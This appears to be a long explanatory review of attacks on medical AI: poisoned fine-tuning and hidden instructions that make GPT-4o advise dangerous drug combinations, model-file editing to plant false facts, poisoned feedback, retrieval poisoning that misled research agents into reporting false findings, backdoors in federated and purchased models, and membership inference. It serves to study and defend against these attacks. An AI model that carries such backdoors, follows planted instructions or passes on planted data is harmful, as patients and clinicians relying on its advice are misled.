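This attack needs access to the fine-tuning examples but not to the model's parameters. The researchers tested it with 44 questions that were written with advice from an oncologist and expanded to 1,936 question-and-answer pairs by adding synonyms. The poisoned models used the attacker's terms much more often than the clean ones. Das and colleagues call these terms "trigger words", but the terms appear in the model's answer, not its input, so they do not activate a backdoor.

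Das and colleagues found that poisoning hardly affected measures of fluency but lowered ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the wording matches correct answers. ROUGE fell from 0.85 to 0.69 for the original BioGPT and from 1.00 to 0.73 for the version trained on hospital notes. A hospital with a good set of reference answers might therefore have noticed the poisoning, although the paper says that standard measures can hardly distinguish the poisoned answers from clean ones.

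*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of GPT-4, GPT-4o and several open models. The researchers had GPT-4 summarise 1,200 discharge notes from intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital and write honest and malicious answers for three tasks. The malicious answers advised against COVID-19 vaccination, prescribed ibuprofen together with warfarin (which can cause serious bleeding), or ordered unnecessary scans. The researchers used 1,000 notes for fine-tuning and 200 for testing.

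They also tried an attack that required no training, adding a malicious instruction to the text the model receives before the user's question. The table below gives the results for GPT-4o as shares of the test patients.

| GPT-4o's advice | Unmodified | Hidden instruction | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Recommends the dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
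| Orders a CT scan | 64.2% | 90.1% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Orders an MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

The size of these changes depended heavily on how much of the data was false. The poisoned models learned only from malicious answers, and the effect shrank when the researchers mixed in honest ones. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect grew until about 75 percent of the examples were malicious, then levelled off. Since there was no trigger, every honest answer taught the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted. A data analyst or an outside contractor might control three-quarters of a fine-tuning set, but a clerk who writes a few dozen examples would not.

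Yang and colleagues conclude that poisoning hardly affected performance on medical exams. That slightly understates the effect of the vaccine attack, where accuracy on one exam fell from 73.6 to 69.9 percent, a drop nearly four times its standard error. But the hospital could have seen this drop only by training a clean model for comparison. The model poisoned to order unnecessary scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart on another exam.

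Checking the advice might not have revealed the poisoning either, because clean models disagree so much. Unmodified GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every test patient, while unmodified Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, recommended it to only 8 percent. A hospital that compared the poisoned GPT-4o with Llama-2 would have found that the poisoned model recommended the vaccine more often.

Rewording the input reduced the attack success rate by an average of 43 percent for the poisoned GPT-4o, but by only 17 percent for Llama-3.3 70B. When the attacker had also used reworded prompts in training, the reduction fell to about 10 percent for GPT-4o and to zero for Llama. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The newer ones were no more resistant than the older ones, but the study cannot show whether this is true of the models that hospitals can buy in 2026.

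### Editing the model file

Someone with write access to the model file can change a medical fact stored in the model without training it on false examples. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this on four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. The method changes one layer, which contains about 1.1 percent of a model's weights.

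The method treats the layer as a store of associations. A subject such as insulin produces a list of numbers called a key, k. The layer multiplies the key by its weights W to give a value, v = Wk, which helps determine how the model completes a sentence about insulin. The attacker finds a value v′ that makes the false completion likely, and then replaces W with

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

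where C is a matrix that describes how keys vary. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v′, so the layer now returns the false value for insulin. For any other key q, the output changes by

(v′ − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

which is close to zero if q has little in common with k. The model's answers on unrelated subjects therefore stay much the same.

Han and colleagues edited language models with 1,025 false biomedical statements. The edits made the false completions more likely and the true ones less likely, even when the researchers reworded the prompt. The models' perplexity on ordinary text did not change. In a separate test, the researchers edited Llama-3 8B with false statements related to questions from the US medical licensing exam, and its answers changed in 36 percent of cases. This figure does not measure the fall in accuracy, because the original model also makes mistakes and a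 changed answer is not always wrong.

In Han and colleagues' comparison, editing was also better than fine-tuning, both at planting the false fact and at leaving other answers unchanged. Das and colleagues found almost the reverse when they edited BioGPT. Its ROUGE scores fell to 0.25 and 0.31, much lower than after fine-tuning, and some of its text became less coherent. The two comparisons used different models, and Han and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer to fit individual statements, which is not how a hospital would normally adapt a model. Neither study shows which attack would be harder to notice in use.

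The main limit on this attack is the access it requires. A clerk or labeller can't replace a model file, but an engineer, a vendor or someone who uploads altered models to a public website can. Han and colleagues suggest comparing the file's *hash*, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the original developer published. Even a tiny edit changes the hash. Legitimate fine-tuning changes it too, so a hospital that adapts its model would need to record a new hash after each approved change.

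### Human feedback

Feedback lets people influence a model without writing any answers. In the usual method, a rater sees two answers, A and B, and chooses the better one. The developers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose honest raters compare a guideline drug with a company's drug 100 times and prefer the guideline drug in 80. The fitted difference in scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, in favour of the guideline drug. If an attacker adds 100 false comparisons that all favour the company's drug, that drug is preferred 120 times to 80, and the difference becomes ln(120/80), or about 0.41, in its favour.

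The next stage of training can turn this narrow majority into very one-sided advice. The developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty, β, for departing from its earlier behaviour. At the theoretical optimum, this training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(difference/β). With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that had preferred the guideline drug by four to one would prefer the company's drug by about 14 to one. Developers usually stop before the optimum, so the real shift would probably be smaller.

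In this example, the attacker needs more than 60 false comparisons to change which drug ranks higher, whether the hospital has collected 1,000 ratings or 100,000 on other subjects. The protection comes from honest ratings of the same two drugs. Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, in which 100 to 200 false examples bias a hospital model's prescribing, is therefore plausible for drugs that raters seldom compare, but much less so for a common choice with several hundred honest ratings.

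This calculation is no substitute for an experiment, and none of the medical studies described above poisoned human ratings. Rando and Tramèr studied how poisoned feedback can train a model to comply with harmful requests when it sees a secret phrase. Someone attacking a hospital's tuning would also work through the feedback data. But a company promoting its drug would want the model to favour the drug for ordinary patients, without a secret phrase, and would have to outweigh honest clinicians who disagree. A hospital would also have far fewer raters than a large AI company, which would give each rater more influence but make one person's unusual preferences easier to notice.

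Some hospitals might skip the reward model and fine-tune directly on the answers that staff liked. The closest evidence would then be Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, though the same caveat applies because their attacker controlled most or all of the examples.

### Retrieved documents and patient notes

Many medical systems search a collection of documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The software converts the question and each document into lists of numbers, compares them, and places the closest matches in the model's context. To affect the advice, a false document has to rank highly in this search and then sway the model's answer. Its share of the collection matters much less. If the system retrieves three documents, one false guideline among 100,000 could become a third of the evidence for an answer.

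In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval in systems that answer questions about chest X-rays. Their attacker cannot alter the model but can add pairs of images and reports during routine updates to the collection. The researchers wrote false reports, generated synthetic X-rays, and combined the two so that an image and its report contradicted each other. The table shows the F1 scores of LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model that reads images and text, on two public datasets.

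| Condition | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.0 | 88.4 |
| Clean retrieval | 79.0 | 91.5 |
| False reports, 35% poisoning | 53.7 | 86.3 |
| False images, 35% poisoning | 67.2 | 84.2 |
| Both, 15% poisoning | 59.3 | 81.0 |
| Both, 35% poisoning | 51.4 | 74.9 |

The strongest attack made the model perform worse than if it had retrieved nothing. On the first dataset, false reports alone caused most of the drop in performance, and an insider could write these without knowing how to generate images. Some versions of the attack also used the retrieval software's internal calculations to make false items rank higher, which would require more access.

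Zuo and colleagues call 35 percent a minimal level of poisoning, but few insiders could corrupt that much of a hospital's collection. Their test at 15 and 35 percent also does not support their conclusion that a single false item can steer the answers, though one well-chosen document might.

Gyevnár and colleagues provide better evidence about single items, though not in medicine. In July 2026 they reported on three AI research agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each topic, such as hiring discrimination, European fertility rates or the safety of self-driving cars, they altered a real public dataset, added a misleading description and placed it where the agents' searches could find it. The prompts did not mention any dataset.

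The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84 percent of 450 runs. In 49.6 percent, the false findings reached the final report without a warning or caveat, and the agents flagged a problem in only 6 percent. Codex was fully misled in 31 percent of its runs, Claude in 55 percent and Gemini in 62 percent. One agent claimed that the false dataset came from a pre-registered study. In some runs, the agents criticised the genuine dataset, apparently because they had read doubts about its methods in the false dataset's description.

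More critical prompts reduced the number of false conclusions, mainly because the agents downloaded the false dataset less often. They did not become reliably better at recognising it. When told to behave like a rigorous scientist, the agents were still fully misled in 16.7 percent of runs. The researchers then added an audit of where each dataset came from, which included looking for papers that cited it, checking for odd statistics and comparing it with related data. With the audit, the agents were never fully misled, although they still used the false dataset in 40 percent of runs.

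A hospital could require a similar audit before adding a guideline or study to its collection. The audit would help less with a patient's notes, which have no citations and often no independent copy. If a clerk adds a false allergy to a chart, a language model that reads the chart may advise against the right drug in its next answer. A physician who checks that advice against the chart will see the same false allergy and may confirm the mistake.

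An attacker could also hide an instruction to the model in a note. Yang and colleagues showed that GPT-4o can respond strongly to malicious text in its context, but they put their instruction in the operator's settings, where a model normally receives instructions. Their attack was also less effective on another set of patients, whose notes often described completed treatment. For those patients, GPT-4 tended not to invent problems with the vaccine. Yang and colleagues recommend letting users see all the instructions a model receives. For a patient's chart, the hospital would also have to save the exact notes the model read, just as the bank would have to save its table of past loans.

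## Do shared training and purchased models widen the risk?

A hospital that carefully guards its own records and documents can still use a model that someone elsewhere has corrupted if it trains the model jointly with other hospitals or buys it from a vendor. Joint training gives a clerk little extra power, but much more to anyone who can alter what a hospital sends to the others. A vendor has even more influence because every customer starts from the vendor's weights.

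### One round of federated learning

Federated learning proceeds in rounds. A central server sends the current model to the members, and each member trains it on its own records. Each then sends back an update, the difference between its new weights and the old ones. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's usual rule as

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + (η/n) · Σ (Lᵢ − Gₜ)

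where Gₜ is the shared model in round t, Lᵢ is member i's version after local training, n is the number of members, and η controls how far the shared model moves. If every member takes part and η is 1, the new model is the plain average of the local ones.

Suppose five hospitals jointly train the dosing line from the earlier example, 20 + 10x. The weight on x is now 10, and four honest hospitals send updates to it of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3. The fifth wants the weight to fall to zero, so that the model recommends 20 mg for everyone. The average update must be −10 and the total −50, so the fifth hospital sends −53.8 and determines the result alone. *GuardFed* (2025) cites a general finding that no linear combination of updates, including any weighted average, can tolerate even one such member.

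Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits extreme updates. The median of the five updates is 0.9. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, gives 0.83. Both are close to the 0.95 that the four honest hospitals would have produced alone. Norm bounding shrinks any update larger than a set limit to that limit. With a limit of 1.5, the −53.8 update becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.46.

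These rules reduce the attacker's influence but do not remove it. An update of 0.5 would have the same effect on the median and the trimmed mean as −53.8, so a careful attacker would send 0.5, which looks ordinary. The attacker also has more influence when honest hospitals disagree. If their updates were −3, 0.5, 1.5 and 4.8, the honest average would still be 0.95, but a very low fifth value would reduce the median to 0.5 and the trimmed mean to −0.33, which would move the model in the wrong direction.

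### The early attacks and the objection to them

Abtahi and colleagues call federated learning a risk amplifier. They argue that a dishonest hospital can send poisoned updates without exposing its records, that carefully sized updates can get past robust aggregation, and that few institutions could recognise a malicious update. They did not test these claims. They describe robust aggregation as inadequate but still recommend it as the main defence for their shared pathology model.

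The first experimental evidence came from Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Their attacker trains a model with a backdoor and then scales up the update so that the backdoor survives averaging, much as the fifth hospital did. In an image task with 100 participants, one scaled update in a single round raised the attack success rate to almost 100 percent without reducing accuracy on ordinary images, though the success rate then declined gradually. Poisoning only the participant's data, without scaling the update, had no such effect in a single round.

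An attacker who could alter model updates needed to control 1 percent of the participants to do as well as an attacker who controlled 20 percent but could alter only their training data. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, controlling eight was enough for a 50 percent success rate. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many participants an attacker limited to altering data would need, with 400 in the introduction and 2.5 percent, or about 2,000, in the results.

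Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, attacked the robust rules to make the model fail in general. Their attacker controlled 20 of 100 members. For each weight, the attacker estimated which way the honest members were moving it and sent values just beyond their range in the opposite direction. These small shifts added up over as many as 2,000 rounds. The table shows error rates on two medical datasets for an attacker who could not see the honest members' data.

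| Dataset and rule | No attack | Labels flipped | Updates altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue images, trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% |
| Colorectal tissue images, median | 17% | 17% | 57% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, trimmed mean | 2% | 5% | 14% |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, median | 3% | 4% | 17% |

The breast cancer test had only 455 training records, fewer than five per member, so it hardly resembles a group of hospitals. The attack became effective on images of handwritten digits only when the attacker controlled more than 10 to 15 percent of the members.

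Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, objected that nobody could control such shares in practice. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which uses federated learning for its phone keyboard. The team noted that an attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of that keyboard's users. They considered it realistic for an attacker to poison the data on up to 0.1 percent of devices, or to alter the updates from up to 0.01 percent. At those levels, accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less under robust rules, and norm bounding worked as well as more elaborate methods.

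Even plain averaging did fairly well, though the paper gives inconsistent figures. When 0.01 percent of devices sent altered updates, accuracy on handwriting fell by 10 points according to the introduction, but by about 2 according to the results section. Much of the protection came from chance. The server picked 50 of 34,000 devices in each round, so with 0.01 percent of devices compromised, an attacker's device would take part in only about one round in 200.

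Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated 50 organisations that all took part in every round. Data poisoning had no effect, even with plain averaging. They didn't test altered updates in this setting because they thought the attack impractical. They reasoned that contracts bind hospitals and banks, that professionals maintain their software, and that an attacker would have to stay inside the system for a long time.

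### Which assumptions fit 20 to 50 hospitals?

| | Members | Attacker's share | Can the attacker alter updates? | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 100 or about 80,000 | One member upwards | Yes | Backdoor |
| Fang and colleagues | 100 | Usually 20% | Yes | General failure |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, devices | 1,000 to 34,000 | At most 0.1% judged realistic | On at most 0.01% | General failure |
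| Shejwalkar and colleagues, organisations | 50 | A small share of the people supplying data | No | General failure |
| One dishonest hospital | 20 to 50 | 2–5% | Only an engineer or intruder could | Either |

A dishonest hospital makes up a much larger share of the participants than Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for compromised phones, and it takes part in every round. Plain averaging is therefore unsafe against anyone who can alter the hospital's updates. With a robust rule, one hospital out of 20 probably could not ruin the model for everyone, because it falls short of the 10 to 15 percent of participants in Fang and colleagues' test. Two or three hospitals could reach that level. Abtahi and colleagues imagine three to five of the European Union's 27 member states, or 11 to 19 percent, corrupting models trained through the planned European Health Data Space.

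A contract does not restrain an intruder, so the argument about contracts is weaker than it looks. The five hacking campaigns that Rahi and colleagues timed lasted 517 days on average, which they regard as a minimum because the catalogue lists campaigns only after someone has publicly identified the attacker. A campaign can move between victims, so the figure doesn't show how long an intruder would stay in one hospital, but it does make a long stay credible.

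The risk depends most on the attacker's goal. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower accuracy for everyone, and they acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. Their results are good evidence that a hospital consortium can resist such sabotage, but little evidence that it can stop an attacker from making a pathology model miss one rare cancer. Robust aggregation could also make the model miss that cancer without any attack. If only three of 20 hospitals treat it, a median may discard what those three have learned.

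Federated learning changes much less for a clerk. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 250 poisoned records among the 20,000 from one of 50 hospitals. These would be 1.25 percent of that hospital's data, and the hospital's update would count for a fiftieth of the average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging cancelled most of an unscaled backdoor. Their participants took part only occasionally, though, and a hospital would reinforce the backdoor in every round. The clerk's influence is probably about as small as if the hospitals had pooled their records, but with federated learning no coordinator can check the records for anything odd.

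Recent experiments support this division between sabotage and backdoors. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), one attacker among 12 members sent random noise instead of updates. Plain averaging failed completely. A trimmed mean and a median both withstood the attack, but the median reached only about 60 percent accuracy. *Privacy-preserving multimodal federated learning pipeline for cyber-resilient healthcare systems* reports a test of a medical system that combines robust aggregation with privacy protections. The system's overall score, which would not reveal a backdoor, fell from 0.953 to 0.879 as the share of malicious members rose from zero to 30 percent, while the strongest alternative's score fell from 0.928 to 0.814.

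The backdoor results are more worrying. *Secure yet fragile* covers medical models that combine images and text. With plain averaging, attack success rates reached 99.93 percent on pathology images and 100 percent on tissue images. One alternative training method cut the attack success rate to zero on abdominal scans but remained highly vulnerable on tissue images, so a consortium could not safely rely on a result from another kind of image.

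Some defences stop narrowly targeted attacks. *Defending the Edge* (2025) describes a detector that kept backdoor success below 2 percent in a group of 10 members, while an older detector let it exceed 60 percent. In *Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances*, a median-based defence raised accuracy on the one class under attack from almost zero to about 93 percent when 10 to 40 percent of members were malicious. That test used electrical signals, and the attack had no hidden trigger.

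### Privacy also protects the attacker

Updates can leak information about patients, so many federated systems use *secure aggregation* to hide each member's update from the server. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel when the server adds everything up. In the worked example, the server could recover only the total of the five updates, −50. That total would show that something was wrong but not which hospital had sent −53.8. The server also could not calculate a median, which requires the separate values.

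Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that secure aggregation makes their attack easier for this reason. They also tested an attacker whose updates the server can see. This attacker trained the backdoored model with a penalty for looking unusual, and its updates evaded even fairly sophisticated detectors. Giving up privacy would therefore help an investigator but would not guarantee that anyone noticed the attack.

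Several schemes try to combine privacy with protection against poisoning. The one in *Fast, Private, and Protected* lets the shared model recover after a bad round and uses reputation scores to choose who takes part in later rounds, without comparing individual updates. This works against random noise, which damages the model at once. But a backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so the attacker's reputation might never suffer. The method would also struggle to identify an attacker if all 20 hospitals took part in every round, because they would all share the blame for a bad one.

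A member could instead supply a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is below a size limit. The limit would exclude an update of −53.8 but not one of 0.5. Another option is to limit each member's influence and add random noise to the result, a form of differential privacy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this only partly weakened their attack and also made the model less accurate. *GuardFed* describes defences in which the server scores updates on its own clean dataset. These defences require collecting trustworthy patient data in one place, which hospitals often adopt federated learning to avoid.

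### Purchased models

Robust aggregation doesn't protect against a backdoor in a starting model bought from a vendor, because it compares members' updates and the backdoor is present before the first update. If no hospital has patients with the trigger, the honest updates don't train the model to ignore it.

The dosing model with a trigger, 20 + 10x − 40t, shows why a backdoor can also survive when one hospital fine-tunes a purchased model. Training changes the weight on t according to how the squared error would change with it:

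2 · (predicted dose − true dose) · t

This is zero for every patient with t = 0, so the weight stays at −40 no matter how many such patients the hospital adds. A penalty on large weights would slowly shrink it. If the penalty removed 0.01 percent of the weight at each step, the weight would be about −36 after 1,000 steps and −15 after 10,000.

A neural network is less predictable because it uses the same weights for many purposes, so training on ordinary patients can disturb a backdoor by accident. But hospitals often keep the vendor's weights fixed and train only the last layer or a small add-on, which leaves intact the parts of the network that recognise the trigger. If the hospital replaces the last layer to predict a different disease, the trigger may no longer produce the answer the attacker wanted.

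Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors persist. Souly and colleagues' pretraining backdoors did not survive later training, whereas some of Hu and colleagues' did. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, backdoors with common triggers tended to fade sooner, probably because honest participants' data overwrote them. Even so, a weak backdoor lasted more than 20 training rounds. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* describes a later attack, Chameleon, that makes backdoors last longer after the attacker has left.

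None of these experiments used a commercial medical model. Abtahi and colleagues assume that a vendor's backdoor would survive its customers' fine-tuning. They cite research on backdoors designed to survive it, but they did not test the assumption. A hospital should not expect fine-tuning to remove a backdoor from a model it has bought, although a backdoor that was not designed to survive fine-tuning might well disappear.

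Someone can also tamper with a model after training, as Han and colleagues did when they edited false medical facts into model files. The hash check they suggest is useful only if the vendor's own file was clean. Abtahi and colleagues cite the attack on SolarWinds, in which intruders compromised the process that produced the company's software and so reached thousands of its customers. A customer who checked the hash of a compromised update would have found that it matched. That attack involved ordinary software, and Abtahi and colleagues give no example of a medical model poisoned in this way.

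A tampered model file can do harm even if its weights are correct. Developers have often shared models in Python's pickle format, which can run hidden commands when someone opens the file. An attacker could use those commands to reach the hospital's records without changing the model's advice. Hospitals can block this attack by accepting only formats that store numbers and cannot contain commands.

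## Can a model reveal whose records it was trained on?

A model can leak information about the patients in its training data even if nobody has tampered with it. In membership inference, an attacker who already has at least part of a person's record tries to work out whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained a model on everyone it treated last year, membership shows only that the person went there. But *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that uses only the records of diabetic patients to predict which of them will need readmission. An attacker who learns that a neighbour's record was among them can conclude that she very probably has diabetes.

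The attacker gains something only if their copy of the record lacks the sensitive fact. A clerk who can open a neighbour's chart can read the diagnosis without an attack. An employer or insurer that knows the neighbour's age, weight and blood pressure, but not her illnesses, would have more to learn.

### A threshold on the model's error

Training usually reduces a model's error more on the records it learns from than on other records. The loss-threshold attack exploits this difference. The attacker submits a person's details, compares the model's answer with the true one, and guesses that the person's record was in the training data if the error is below a chosen threshold. This takes a single query, but the attacker must know the true answer.

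The dosing line 20 + 10x, fitted to five patients, shows the attack's main weakness. Suppose a sixth patient has x = 4 but needs only 30 mg a week. If the developers leave her out, the model recommends 60 mg, which is 30 mg too high. If they include her, the best-fitting line becomes 23.75 + 6.25x, and the model recommends 48.75 mg, which is still 18.75 mg too high. With an error threshold of 10 mg, the attacker would conclude in both cases that she was not a member. But the attacker would wrongly count a new patient with x = 4 who needs 60 mg as a member of the original dataset, because the line fits that dose exactly. A single threshold therefore misses the unusual patient, even though she is the more exposed of the two because including her changes the model more.

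Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, linked the attack's success to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training records than on new ones. They measured success by the attacker's *advantage*, which is the share of members the attacker correctly identifies (the true-positive rate) minus the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members (the false-positive rate).

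Suppose a diagnostic model is right about 95 percent of its training patients and 85 percent of new ones. An attacker who guesses "member" whenever the model is right would identify 95 percent of the members but also wrongly label 85 percent of the non-members. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these rates, 10 percentage points, which equals the gap in the model's accuracy. For a dosing model whose errors follow a bell curve, the advantage depends on how much larger the errors' standard deviation is for new patients than for training patients. Yeom and colleagues' formula gives an advantage of about 5 points if it is 10 percent larger and about 32 points if it is twice as large.

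A model that does not overfit can still leak which records it was trained on. Yeom and colleagues built a training method that hid this information in the model's answers so that only someone with a secret key could read it. The method reduced accuracy by just 1 to 5 percent. An engineer or vendor could do the same, though a data-level attacker could not.

### Shadow models

An attacker who doesn't know how the target model behaves on its own training records can study imitations of it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, introduced shadow models for this purpose. The attack has four steps:

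1. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data, or generates artificial ones.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on different parts of this data, to imitate the target.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with records it has and has not seen, and labels every output "member" or "non-member".
4. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart, and applies it to the target's output for the person in question.

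When Shokri and colleagues tried to tell whether a record from a dataset of Texas hospital discharges had been used to train a model, they were right more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They concluded that a hospital takes a risk if it trains a model on such records and lets the public query it.

Later researchers found that much of this effort was unnecessary. *ML-Leaks* (2018) describes an attack that uses one shadow model instead of several and works without knowledge of the target model's structure. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that a simple threshold on the model's confidence was almost as accurate as a neural network trained on the outputs of shadow models. But these attacks shared the weakness shown in the dosing example. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*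 (2024) explains that early attacks used one threshold for all records, and that adjusting it for each record makes membership inference much more effective.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, used shadow models to set a separate standard for each person. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the person's record and half without it. Each model receives the person's details and returns a probability p for the true answer, which the attacker converts into a score:

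φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The conversion spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1, so that the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of the scores from each half, then queries the target model and compares its score, φ_obs, with the two curves:

Λ = N(φ_obs; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ_obs; μ_out, σ²_out)

where N is the height of the bell curve at φ_obs. If Λ is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the person is a member. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations.

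Suppose the shadow models trained without a certain patient's record give her true diagnosis a probability of about 50 percent, so their scores centre on 0. Those trained with her record give it about 88 percent, so their scores centre on 2. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives her diagnosis a probability of 95 percent, its score is 2.94 and Λ is about 49, so this answer is about 49 times as likely if her record was in the training data as if it was not. For a patient with textbook symptoms, the shadow models might return about 95 percent with or without the record. Λ would then be about 1, and the same answer from the target would be no evidence of membership.

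According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test of the same score can identify more members at a given false-positive rate. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) uses the lemma to justify the attack, but notes that the attack relies on several assumptions. In particular, the two curves must be accurate, so the attacker needs similar data and a good idea of how the developers trained the target.

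Training new shadow models for every person also takes a lot of computation. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024) describes an "offline" version that needs less, in which the attacker trains shadow models only on data that excludes the person. The attacker then checks whether the target's score is unusually high for a model that was not trained on the record. *RecPS* (2025) describes this version as slightly less accurate.

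### Why average accuracy is misleading

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, and an attack has a true-positive rate of 10 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. It flags 100 members and 99 non-members. A flagged person therefore has about a 50 percent chance of being a member, compared with 1 percent before the attack.

In a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, this attack would be right only 55 percent of the time. A much worse attack could have the same accuracy. With a true-positive rate of 55 percent and a false-positive rate of 45.1 percent, it would make 550 true accusations and about 44,650 false ones. An accused person would then have a 1.2 percent chance of being a member, hardly more than before the accusation.

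Carlini and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. They found that most earlier attacks did badly by this measure and that the likelihood-ratio attack was ten times as powerful.

The number of candidates also matters. If the attacker could narrow them to 2,000, half of whom were members, the same rates would produce 100 true accusations and one false one. An attacker who knows which clinics contributed records, for example, would start with a shorter list.

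### Individual patients in two large models

In October 2025, two research groups tested models trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) attacked Llemr, an open language model that answers questions about patients' records. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from data its developers had held back. Their attacker could see the probability the model assigned to each token of the correct answer.

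The average loss was 1.96 for members and 2.22 for non-members, equivalent to perplexities of about 7.1 and 9.2. The attack's AUROC for telling members from non-members was 0.539. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the true-positive rate was 1.46 percent. At those rates, among the 100,000 candidates in the earlier example, the attack would correctly flag about 15 members and wrongly flag about 990 non-members. Attacks that focused on the least probable tokens did little better, with an AUROC of at most 0.549.

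A difference this consistent across 20,000 examples is unlikely to be chance, but it may not come from memorisation. When the researchers used ChatGPT to reword the questions and answers, the attack worked just as well, with an AUROC of 0.540. Nemecek and colleagues consider an attack with reworded text more realistic, since attackers seldom have the exact training text. The attack may also have worked because the training questions were slightly easier than the others. Running it on the model before fine-tuning would have helped distinguish this explanation from memorisation. The researchers also did not try shadow models, so a likelihood-ratio attack might find more.

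The second model, EHRMamba2, predicts codes for diagnoses, tests and treatments instead of text. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) scored 10,000 samples from the model's training and test patients, using the average log probability of the least likely tokens. Samples from training patients scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

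That result is reassuring because the attacker had 1,024 tokens of each patient's history, far more than most real attackers would have. But it is an average, so a few patients could still be badly exposed. Tonekaboni and colleagues recommend also examining the risk to individual patients, and checking whether the details that reveal membership could identify the patient.

### Which cohorts trained a cancer model?

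The strongest clinical result so far concerns groups of patients. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack on LORIS, a logistic regression model that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. Anyone can use LORIS through a US government website. The attacker tried to determine which of six public cohorts, each with 35 to 964 patients, were in the training data.

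The researchers trained shadow models on every combination of the six cohorts. They trained a neural network to identify which cohorts a model was trained on from its outputs or parameters. Given the published parameters of LORIS, this network correctly identified the cohort of 964 patients and gave each of the others a probability below 0.1 percent.

The researchers also reconstructed the parameters from the website's answers. This is possible because logistic regression models ln(p/(1 − p)) as a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. Each precise answer gives one linear equation, so an attacker needs only about one well-chosen query per parameter, and this type of model had 22. The website rounds its answers, which made the reconstruction less accurate. The attack still gave the correct cohort a probability of 99 percent, but it also gave 81 percent to a cohort that the developers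 had used only for testing. Both cohorts came from the same original dataset.

The researchers repeated the attack on models they had trained themselves, and the next table shows how often it correctly identified whether a cohort was in the training data. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. In the 35-patient test, the attacker had to tell whether the developers had added the smallest cohort to the 964-patient cohort.

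| Model under attack | Yes-or-no answers | Probabilities | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one training run | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Logistic regression, average of many runs | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 74% | 86% | 63% |
| 35-patient test, one training run | 60% | 62% | 71% |
| 35-patient test, average of many runs | 51% | 92% | 100% |
| 35-patient test, neural network | 53% | 54% | 52% |

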